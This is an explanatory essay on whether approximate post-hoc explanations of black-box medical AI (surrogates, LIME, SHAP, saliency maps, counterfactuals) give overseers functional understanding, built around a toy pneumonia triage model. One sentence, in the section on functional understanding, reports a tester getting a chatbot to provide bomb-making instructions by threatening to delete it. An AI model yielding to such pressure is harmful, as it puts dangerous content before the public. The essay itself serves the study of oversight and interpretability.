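# Can approximate explanations of black-box models give overseers functional understanding, and what would fidelity checks have to show?

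## What is a post-hoc explanation, and how does it approximate a model?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of complex AI systems understandable to the people who use them or have to answer for them. Much of it concerns black-box models, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. Deep neural networks are the best-known example. They pass an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in that arithmetic (the parameters), adjusting them until the outputs fit a large set of past cases. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) points out that diagnostic systems often contain millions of parameters, so looking inside one would not help a doctor follow its reasoning.

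A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour, or of one of its outputs, produced afterwards without changing the model. For example, a doctor whose software advises against admitting a patient might see a short list of the symptoms that counted most. Philosophers of medicine disagree about the worth of such a list because it only approximates what the software does. Defenders hold that it can still give functional understanding, roughly the ability to say how the outputs depend on the inputs without knowing the mechanism. Critics doubt this, and some, such as Rudin (2018) in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argue for using models that people can interpret in the first place. The disagreement is partly about what "approximate" means, which differs between methods.

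### The world, the model and the explanation

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a chain of three parts. The first, f, is the true relation in the world, for example between a patient's condition and the need for hospital care. Developers train a model, h, to approximate f. An explanation method then produces a second model, g, which approximates h and is therefore one step further from f.

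Reliability concerns the link between h and f, or how often the model's outputs are right about the world. A good explanation does not guarantee that the model is reliable. Oh and Jin discuss neural networks that detected a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays and did well on test images from the same sources as their training images. Maps highlighting parts of each image showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, the small labels that tell left from right. Researchers confirmed this by swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the markers had matched the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different places, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

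### A pneumonia model, real and invented

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem in an earlier American project, from the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. A less accurate system, trained on the same data to produce readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide who could go home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that lowered their death rate.

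The team inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule too, although nobody had found it inside them. They decided against using the networks on patients because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The team instead chose logistic regression, a simpler model that scores each patient with a weighted sum of features. It had learned the same error about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and correct it.

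An invented model, much smaller than these, allows a comparison of explanations against the whole truth about what they explain. Suppose that a hospital's software uses two facts about each pneumonia patient: whether the signs are severe (S = 1) or mild (S = 0), and whether the patient has asthma (A = 1) or not (A = 0). It refers a patient to hospital exactly when the signs are severe and there is no asthma:

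h = S(1 − A), where 1 means "refer" and 0 means "do not refer".

Of 1,000 patients, 200 are severe, and 30 of those have asthma. The model therefore refers 170. Suppose also that every severe patient needs hospital care and no mild one does, so that f = S. The model is then right about 970 patients and wrong about the 30 severe asthmatics. The overseer, a person who must accept, override, stop or answer for the model's decisions, sees the referrals but not the formula.

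### Imitating the whole model

A surrogate is a simpler model built to imitate a black-box model, and a global surrogate is built to imitate it on all inputs. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) built a global surrogate for a random forest that classed patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Their algorithm generated artificial patients, ran the forest on them and grew a single decision tree to imitate the forest's answers.

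One branch of the tree classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had one of several apparently irrelevant diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician the researchers interviewed knew of no connection between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested that such patients had at least seen a doctor, who may have recommended ways to lower their risk. The effect was also present in the forest, so the tree had revealed an error much like the one about asthma.

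A surrogate is judged by how well it agrees with the model, whether or not the model is right. On a set of prostate cancer data, Bastani and colleagues' forest scored 0.749 against the correct answers on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. The tree they extracted from the forest had an F1 of 0.900 when they compared its answers with the forest's.

The rule "refer if severe" is an obvious global surrogate for the triage model. It agrees with the model on 970 of 1,000 patients, or 97%. The other 30 are the severe patients with asthma. The rule disagrees with the model on every one of them, so it hides the model's one fault. Real surrogates also fit some groups worse than others, though the differences are smaller. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how accurately global surrogates matched the model for different subgroups,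 and found gaps between subgroups of 0 to 13.5%. Gaps remained even when the researchers trained the black-box model on equal numbers of people from each subgroup.

### Imitating the model near one input: LIME

A simple model that cannot match a complicated one everywhere may still match it closely in a small region. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates this with a linear model, which cannot trace all of a complicated boundary between two classes but can closely approximate a short stretch of it. A local surrogate uses this to explain a single output.

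The most influential version is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any model, since it only needs to run the model and see what comes out. It proceeds as follows:

1. Describe the input in units that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, each present or absent; for an image they are patches of similar pixels.
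2. Perturb the input by switching off random selections of these units, which gives thousands of variants.
3. Run the model on every variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to its closeness to the original input.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, in which close variants count for more than distant ones.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. A large positive coefficient on a word means that, in the neighbourhood of this text, its presence pushes the output up. With h for the black-box model, where Ribeiro and colleagues write f, LIME chooses the explanation that solves

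ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(h, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

In this formula x is the input, G is the family of candidate explanations, and "argmin" means the candidate with the smallest total. L measures how badly g matches h around x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear explanations Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted sum of squared errors over the variants z:

L(h, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (h(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

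Here z′ is the readable description of z, D is a distance between inputs, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. The penalty Ω rules out any explanation with more than K features. K was 10 in many of the experiments.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that one prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, in which "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

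Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where LIME fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole image. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to x, no linear explanation will fit. Chance also affects the explanations, because LIME generates the variants at random. They considered LIME fairly robust to this, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

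In the triage model there are only two facts to switch on and off, which gives four combinations. An ordinary least-squares fit that weights all four equally, in effect LIME without the fourth step, gives

g = 0.25 + 0.5S − 0.5A.

| Patient | Model h | "Refer if severe" | Linear fit g | g with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, no asthma | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mild, asthma | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
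| Severe, no asthma | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Severe, asthma | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the overseer reads any score above 0.5 as "refer", the linear fit matches the model on every patient. It also shows that asthma counts against referral, a fault that the severity rule hid. But it gives asthma the same coefficient, −0.5, for every patient. In the model, asthma lowers the output by 1 for severe patients and has no effect for mild ones, so the linear fit wrongly suggests that asthma matters in mild cases.

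Weighting by closeness reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Suppose a combination's weight halves for each fact that differs from the patient's. Around a severe patient with asthma, the coefficient on asthma becomes −0.67, nearer to the true −1. Around a mild patient without asthma, it becomes −0.33, nearer to the true 0. The same model has two different explanations, and neither holds outside its neighbourhood.

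### Attributions, saliency maps and counterfactuals

LIME is one of several feature attribution methods, which divide an output among the features of the input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods share one form, a baseline plus a separate contribution for each feature:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ.

Each z′ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and each φ is that feature's share of the credit. They showed that only one set of shares, the Shapley values from cooperative game theory, meets three requirements: the contributions must add up to the model's actual output, an absent feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall when the model changes to depend on it more. Their method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), estimates these values. It starts from the model's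 average output, reveals the features one at a time, measures how the expected output changes at each step, and averages these changes over every possible order.

If all four combinations of severity and asthma are equally common, the average output is 0.25. For the severe patient with asthma, learning first that the signs are severe raises the expected output to 0.5, and then learning of the asthma lowers it to 0. In the other order, asthma lowers it from 0.25 to 0 and severity changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives +0.125 for severity and −0.375 for asthma, which add to the baseline of 0.25 to give the model's output of 0. For a mild patient with asthma, the same procedure gives −0.125 to each fact. Each figure is a share of the difference between the output for this patient and the average output. A reader could easily mistake the asthma figure for the effect of having asthma,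 but this patient would stay at home with or without it. In larger models the exact calculation is hard, and Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimates simplify it by assuming that the features are independent of each other.

Saliency maps do a similar job for images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the score that a network gives to a class such as "dog". Near a particular image they replaced the network's complicated function with a straight-line approximation,

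score(I) ≈ wᵀI + b,

where I is the image as a list of pixel values and w is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. The map shows the size of each entry in w. Bright pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most. One backward pass through the network is enough to compute it, but the method needs access to the network's derivatives, so unlike LIME it cannot explain just any model.

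A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but they note that several different counterfactuals may be more useful than the nearest one, for instance if the nearest involves something the person cannot change. For the severe asthmatic, the counterfactual is that the model would have referred this patient if they did not have asthma. This is exactly true of the model, but it does not show how the model treats anyone else. Nor does it imply that asthma makes pneumonia safer, because a counterfactual of this kind describes how the model's output depends on its inputs and requires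 no knowledge of causes in the world.

### Three ways of being approximate

When critics say that a post-hoc explanation "only approximates" its model, they can mean that the two give different outputs, that they compute their outputs differently, or that the explanation omits factors the model uses.

Differences in output are the easiest to detect, because running both the triage model and the rule "refer if severe" on all 1,000 patients will reveal the 30 disagreements.

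A surrogate can pass such a test even if its computation differs from the model's. The linear fit, with its cut-off, gives the model's decision every time, but it adds two separate effects where the model multiplies. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared them in pairs, on average only 52% of the corresponding branching points were identical, rising to 67% with ten times as many artificial patients. Two trees that branch differently cannot both follow the forest's computation, so these results count against a literal reading of their claim that a surrogate tree which approximates the model well "mirrors the computation" of the model. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) defines "external fidelity" as agreement in predictions and states that it does not guarantee that the surrogate reaches its decisions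 in the same way as the original.

Omission is often deliberate, as with LIME's limit of K features. An explanation can also omit something and still match the model's outputs. At a hospital that never saw an asthmatic patient, "refer if severe" would match the triage model perfectly, and the omission of asthma would become apparent only when the first severe asthmatic arrived.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

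Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's outputs over a stated set of inputs. There are several ways to score it, and the choice of inputs matters as much as the score. For example, the severity rule has a fidelity of 97% over all patients but 0% over severe asthmatics.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation identifies what in the input or the model produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. They note that the literature uses these terms inconsistently. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it corresponds to the model's behaviour near the input, which is a matter of fidelity. A fidelity check is any test of an explanation's fidelity or faithfulness to the model it explains.

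Plausibility depends on what people already believe. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible interpretation as one that is convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful. In the triage example, doctors would find "refer if severe" convincing because it is what a sensible doctor would do, but it is wrong about the patients in danger. They would find an explanation in which asthma counts against referral absurd, even though the model does treat asthma that way.

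Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, but would learn nothing about which words the model relied on.

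An explanation simpler than its model loses information by design, so it is unlikely to be faithful on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to establish which models, tasks or input regions an explanation is faithful enough to be used for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still takes this view and concludes that the result of a check must also be a matter of degree. For the triage model, the input regions are easy to separate by severity. Among severe patients, the linear fit correctly shows that asthma lowers the chance of referral, but it halves the size of the effect. Among mild patients, it shows an effect that the model does not have.

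## What does it mean to understand a model functionally?

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine partly by claiming that they improve a doctor's functional understanding of a black-box model. They do not define "functional understanding", and other writers use the phrase for quite different things. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues observe more generally in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) that researchers rarely investigate what understanding is, even though the point of explaining an AI system is to bring it about.

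"Functional understanding" has at least three senses. Psychologists use it to mean understanding what a thing is for. In the medical debate, it means being able to predict how a model's outputs change with its inputs. Some philosophers of AI use it to mean understanding how all the parts of a model work together.

### Purpose, prediction and organisation

In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld distinguish mechanistic understanding, which is a grasp of parts, processes and immediate causes, from functional understanding, which is a grasp of functions, goals and purposes. For example, a mechanistic explanation of why an alarm clock beeps is that a circuit has closed between a power source and a buzzer, while a functional explanation is that the beeping wakes the owner.

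People who know what something is for can predict some of what it will do without knowing how it works. Anyone who recognises an alarm clock can predict that it will ring at the hour they set, whether its insides are electronic or pneumatic. Knowing what something is for also affects how people generalise. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe an experiment in which participants read about an invented plant, the narp. A gene caused its speckled pattern, and the pattern attracted butterflies that pollinated it. Participants who mentioned the butterflies when asked why narps are speckled were more likely than the rest to expect other features of the pattern, such as high contrast, in a different plant that attracted butterflies.

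Knowing a model's purpose is a poor basis for overseeing it. Predicting from purpose, as with the alarm clock, assumes that the thing works as its designers intended, and an overseer has to catch the cases in which a model does not. The triage software in the earlier example is meant to refer patients who need hospital care. A doctor who knew only this would expect it to refer every severe patient, and would be wrong about the 30 with asthma. Purpose still matters because it is the standard by which those 30 decisions are mistakes. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld make the same point about the clock when they say that people who know what it is for can judge whether it does its job well.

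*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) applied the psychologists' term to AI and broadened it. For Páez, functional understanding of a model's decision concerns both the model's purpose and the relation between its features and its decisions. Methods such as LIME, which don't examine the model's internals, address only that relation, as does the evidence Hatherley and colleagues offer. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations improved people's ability to predict how changing an input might affect a model's output. A doctor who can do this, they argue, has "some degree of causal understanding" of the system. Such a doctor is therefore better placed to decide how much to rely on its outputs and to explain an AI-assisted decision to a patient.

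Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also use the phrase "functional understanding", but for something that LIME and counterfactual explanations cannot provide. They want to know which components a system has formed during training and how these work together to produce the behaviour of the whole. This is closer to a physiologist's interest in the function of a kidney than to a user's interest in an alarm clock. It calls for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal parts by methods like those of the life sciences. For instance, one group of researchers traced how an image classifier detects curves through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. They then built a copy of that part by setting its connections by hand, and the copy responded to test images much as the original did.

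Kästner and Crook also discuss CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this weakness. An explanation that highlighted the label would have shown that it mattered, but not why the model relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

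From here on, "functional understanding" means the ability to say how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, and over what range, without knowing the mechanism. This is close to the sense used in the medical debate, which doesn't include the range. Defenders of post-hoc explanations claim to provide this kind of understanding, and anyone who can run the model can check whether a person has it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which studies inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability. What Kästner and Crook call functional understanding counts here as a form of mechanistic understanding. Using their sense would settle the dispute by definition, because an account built only from inputs and outputs cannot describe components.

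The narrower sense leaves out knowledge that engineers need to repair a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a tester who discovers that threatening to delete a chatbot gets it to provide bomb-making instructions. The tester knows that the safeguard fails, but not which components are responsible or how to fix them. An overseer who only has to decide whether to accept an output may not need to know this.

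### Understanding why, understanding a system, and truth

Philosophers usually distinguish understanding why something is so from objectual understanding, which means understanding a whole subject or system and how its parts depend on one another. A doctor might understand why the triage software did not refer a particular patient, or understand the software as a whole.

Páez argues that understanding-why differs from objectual understanding only in scale. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth, but has never thought about how, knows why the earth is warming. But they cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa, because that takes some grasp of the atmosphere as a system. Páez therefore follows the philosopher Stephen Grimm in treating understanding-why as objectual understanding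 of a small part of a system. The same seems true of the triage software. A doctor told that it kept a severe patient out of hospital "because of the asthma" knows why it did so. To understand why, she would also need to know that asthma makes no difference when the signs are mild.

Philosophers also dispute whether understanding is factive, meaning that it requires truth. Knowledge is factive, since nobody can know something false, and Duncan Pritchard argues that understanding-why is too. Someone who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate the collapse of a bridge. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to conclude that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. Many philosophers are more permissive about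 objectual understanding. Some require only the central propositions to be true, and Catherine Elgin allows scientific understanding to rest on models and idealisations that are literally false.

The falsehood in Newton's theory does no harm to the engineer's understanding of the bridge, because the theory gives right answers to further questions over a known range. Its answers about thicker cables or lighter traffic are right to within any margin that matters for bridges, and physicists know the conditions, such as speeds near that of light, in which it breaks down. The owner who blames vandals, however, will wrongly conclude that a better lock would have saved the house and that new wiring would not have.

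Functional understanding can be factive in the same limited way. The doctor's beliefs about how the model's outputs depend on its inputs have to be true. If she believes that asthma prevents referral in severe cases, it must do so in the model. But her belief can be true even if she learned it from the linear fit, which computes the output differently, adding where the model multiplies.

Páez goes further and claims that machine learning makes a true causal explanation of a decision impossible in principle, because a model may have millions of interdependent internal values. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, disagree, arguing that four standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they do to anything else. On one of these accounts, an explanation is a valid deduction of an event from laws and observations. If someone replaces one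 of the laws with a hundred that jointly entail it, the deduction is harder to follow but just as valid. By this reasoning, a complete list of a network's parameters and arithmetic would truly explain its output, although no doctor could use it. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity prevents people from understanding an explanation but doesn't make it invalid. This is a good reply to Páez's claim of impossibility, but the doctor still needs an account simple enough to follow.

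### Understanding as what a person can do

Nobody can observe a grasp of dependence directly. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to describe understanding through the abilities that go with it. They sort these into six clusters, beginning with the least demanding, and illustrate them with software that ranks job applicants:

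- **Recognising** is knowing what an output means, for example that the software has ranked an applicant called April tenth.
- **Assessing** is judging when an output is inadequate, or too likely to be.
- **Predicting** is anticipating what the system will do with a given input.
- **Intervening** is finding a change that achieves a goal. April might add information to her application that she knows to be influential, or a developer might alter the software.
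- **Explaining** is stating the causes of an output, or describing how the components produce it. Speith and colleagues put it on the same level as intervening.
- **Designing** is specifying the components of a system and their organisation so that it meets set requirements.

Functional understanding includes being able to predict outputs, intervene on inputs, and name the inputs that made a difference, which is one part of explaining. Altering a system's internals or designing a system requires knowledge of the mechanism. Assessing a system also requires knowledge of the world. A doctor may predict without error that the triage software will send severe asthmatics home, yet see nothing wrong with it if she does not know that they need hospital care. Speith and colleagues likewise note that someone without the relevant expertise may be able to explain an output but not tell whether it was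 appropriate.

People can seem to have an ability without understanding anything, by parroting an explanation or making a lucky guess. Speith and colleagues answer this objection by saying that neither counts as really explaining or predicting. Researchers can tell real abilities from apparent ones by asking people to restate an explanation in other words, or to predict a range of counterfactual cases. Asking people whether they feel that they understand is not enough. The range matters because someone who predicts "do not refer" for everybody will be right about 830 of the triage model's 1,000 patients, since the model refers only 170. But for pairs of severe patients who differ only in whether they have asthma, this person will never predict a difference, and the model always produces one.

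Speith and colleagues also consider an objection, adapted from the philosopher Krishnan, that abilities result from understanding but do not constitute it. A person might understand a system but be unable to put that understanding into words. They grant that, on a demanding philosophical account, tests of ability may be only fallible evidence of understanding. This concession matters little for oversight, because a doctor who has to act on an output needs the abilities either way.

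### Páez's case against settling for functional understanding

Hatherley and colleagues defend their position by quoting Páez's point that an account can help people understand a model without representing it truthfully. In the same paper, Páez also argues that explainable AI should not settle for functional understanding, except perhaps where little is at stake, as in recommending books or films. The reasons concern what people can learn by trying out inputs, what happens when the data change, and who is responsible for harm.

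Some explanation tools let users change an input and see the output. Páez argues that this yields only generalisations with a very weak inductive base, because users must generalise from a few observed cases to many unobserved ones. Páez holds that genuine reasoning about what would have happened otherwise is theoretical and draws on knowledge of how the model works. But the same paper also lists changing an input variable and observing the effects among the ways people begin to understand a system.

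The base is weaker when there are more possible inputs. The triage model has only four, so four trials reveal all of its behaviour. With 20 yes-or-no facts there would be more than a million combinations, and with 100 there would be about 10³⁰, of which nobody could try more than a tiny fraction. Random sampling can still support a claim about a definite population. If an explanation were wrong about 1% of the patients in a large hospital's records, the chance that it would correctly predict the model's output for 300 of them drawn at random would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 correct predictions would be good evidence that the explanation is wrong about fewer than 1% of those patients. They would be no evidence about kinds of patients the hospital has never seen, and the remaining errors might all fall on one small group. Similarly, ordinary tests did not reveal CLIP's trouble with labelled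 apples because they did not include any.

Páez's own proposal has the same problem. Páez recommends "interpretative models", which are surrogates such as decision trees, as the best route to objectual understanding of a black box. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez similarly holds that very simple surrogates allow non-experts to understand how an opaque model works globally. A surrogate arranges outputs that researchers have already collected from the black-box model into something a person can reason with. This is a real advantage over a handful of trials, but it adds no evidence about inputs that nobody tried.

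The argument about changing data concerns dataset shift, in which the data a model is used on differ from the data it learned from. Páez points out that a record of accurate predictions does not show that the model's patterns will hold in future, and infers that confidence in them requires at least a local objectual understanding. The premise is correct, but functional understanding involves much more than a record of accuracy. Swapping the laterality markers, for instance, revealed that the chest X-ray networks relied on them. Anyone who knew this, and knew that the markers would no longer match the diagnosis at another hospital, could have predicted trouble there without a description of the networks' components.

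Understanding the mechanism isn't enough either. A doctor who could read the formula S(1 − A) couldn't learn from it whether severe asthmatics at a new hospital need to be admitted. To predict the effects of a shift, she has to know both what the model depends on and what has changed in the world. Knowing the mechanism does help when nobody has thought to vary the relevant input. For example, a researcher who found neurons in CLIP that respond to written words would have a reason to test how labels in an image affect the model.

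Páez also warns that developers may oversimplify functional explanations by tailoring them to what users prefer and expect. Surrogates can be oversimplified in the same way. One way to check for this is to compare the explanation with the model's outputs.

The last argument is about responsibility. Páez holds that nobody can settle who is guilty of a harmful decision from the model's accuracy record alone, and that an inquiry needs to understand why the model produced the unexpected result. Suppose that the triage software sends home a severe asthmatic, who then dies. From a counterfactual explanation, the inquiry learns that the software would have referred the same patient without asthma, which is already much more than an accuracy record provides. Neither this explanation nor a complete account of the mechanism would establish who is to blame, because that depends on who chose the training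 data, who approved the software and what they told the doctors. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, propose "institutional explanations" for medical AI, which would cover such things as the design decisions behind a system and its makers' efforts to avoid bias. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining these with post-hoc explanations. The mechanism may matter to an inquiry for another reason: if inspecting the model's parts would have revealed the fault, developers who never inspected them may have been negligent.

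Páez therefore has a strong case against trusting a model on its track record alone, but the case against functional understanding is strong only for inputs unlike any that people have tried. Surrogates are also weak on such inputs.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a clerk has memorised the triage model's output for each of the four combinations of severity and asthma. The clerk can answer any question about a single patient, but can't say whether asthma ever matters when the signs are mild without comparing the two rows for mild patients. A clerk who can make such comparisons understands the model functionally, since there is nothing else to know about how its outputs depend on its inputs. With 20 facts and a million rows, the gap between reciting rows and comparing them would be very large. Whether the clerk counts as understanding the model therefore depends on whether the question is about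 the output for one patient or the difference asthma makes.

A hospital manager might instead treat the software as an oracle, following its advice because the manager knows that it is right about 97% of patients. Knowing that the software is reliable may be an excellent reason to use it, but the manager still cannot say how any output would change if the patient were different. Running the software again on an altered record would not show that the manager understands it, because the answer would come from the model. If that counted as understanding, anyone who could run a model would understand it perfectly. A test of functional understanding must therefore let people use the explanation but not the model.

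The hardest case is a doctor who predicts the model well only on ordinary patients. She uses the rule "refer if severe", which fails only for severe asthmatics. If she knows that nobody has checked the rule on asthmatics, and uses it only for patients without asthma, she has a modest but real functional understanding of the model. If she applies it to everyone, she is mistaken about where it holds, though she would get the same score on a test that contained no asthmatics. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) similarly holds that AI systems with correct outputs and explanations may still lack understanding if they cannot tell where their patterns apply and where they fail.

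A claim of functional understanding is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a range of inputs and a kind of question. Someone who knows the severity rule can predict which patients without asthma the triage model will refer. Someone who has the linear fit and its cut-off can predict the model's decision for any patient, but not how much difference asthma makes for a particular patient.

A person's job determines how wide the range must be and which questions matter. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) observes that a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things. *Explicating objectual understanding* also lets context set the threshold, and measures understanding by how well people can use a theory, how well it fits the facts and how well justified they are in relying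 on it. The careful doctor is better justified than the careless one because only the careful doctor limits the rule to patients on whom someone has checked it. Hatherley and colleagues claim that post-hoc explanations improve functional understanding. Wang and Yin's experiment supports this claim for questions about changed inputs, on the models and cases that its participants saw. But the general claim specifies neither the inputs nor the questions, so a doctor could not tell from it which patients she may rely on an explanation for.

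## What do critics and defenders of approximate explanations in medicine claim?

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues warned against a near-consensus among academics, governments and civil society groups that medical AI should be explainable. They objected to post-hoc explanations of black-box models, but not to models that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree.

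Babic and colleagues argue that such an explanation need not give the actual reason for an output, or even anything causally related to it. They therefore expect doctors to learn little about the model's inner workings while gaining a false impression that they understand it better, a result the critics call "ersatz understanding". A defender of functional understanding can accept the point about inner workings, because functional understanding does not include them. The point about causes is more serious, because if the factors in an explanation had no causal connection with the output, a doctor could not learn from it how the output depends on the patient's condition.

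Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to explain why. They also doubt that explanations help establish who is responsible for a mistake. Modern systems often contain several black boxes, so an investigator would have to piece together partial, inexact explanations.

They propose instead testing how a device performs in the hands of its intended users, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most medical AI devices as equivalent to something already on the market, usually without a trial. They also suggest letting people change a model's inputs and see its output, much as a doctor and expectant parents might use a decision aid to explore a very premature baby's prospects. This second proposal can itself give functional understanding,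 since a doctor who deleted asthma from a severely ill patient's record and reran the triage software would see the advice change.

Babic and colleagues mainly oppose a rule that would make explanations a condition of selling a device. They accept that inexact explanations can give researchers hypotheses to test. Much of their case is therefore compatible with the claim by Hatherley and colleagues that such explanations are useful.

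### Explaining a decision about one patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, accept that explanations can help developers but warn against using them to justify a decision about a single patient. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, explains their main reason, which they call the interpretability gap. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which area influenced the model's output, but not what in that area mattered. The doctor has to infer this, and will probably assume that the model responded to whatever she herself finds important there.

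Holm replies that developers could add text naming the features in question. This would narrow the gap, but the text would be another claim about the model that someone would have to check. Lists of features can have the same gap. If the triage software reported only that asthma was important, most doctors would assume it counts towards referral, when it actually counts against referral.

Rudin's objection applies to every post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, so nobody would need the model itself. An explanation simpler than its model must therefore leave something out, but what remains can still be true. For example, "The software never refers a patient with asthma" describes only a small part of the triage model, but it is true of every patient. Rudin is right that a surrogate may misrepresent its model for some inputs,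 and a doctor needs to know which ones.

### Is high fidelity the right standard?

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, define a high-fidelity explanation as one that closely emulates how the model arrived at its result. This is a standard of faithfulness, although they call it fidelity. The linear fit would not meet this standard, even with the cut-off that makes its decisions match the triage model's.

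Hatherley and colleagues quote this definition when they set out the critics' case. But Muralidharan and colleagues do not think that patients need high fidelity. They think that how an algorithm reached its recommendation is the wrong kind of information for choosing a treatment, and that a patient needs to see whether the treatment fits her own values.

In one of their cases, an algorithm recommends palliative care for Hal, who has cancer, largely because he plays badminton. Badminton happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. A faithful explanation would reveal this and might lead Hal to choose chemotherapy, although palliative care suits him better. He loves food and would not want six more months of life with nausea and mouth sores. An argument based on chemotherapy's side effects would help him decide well, even if the algorithm had not used them.

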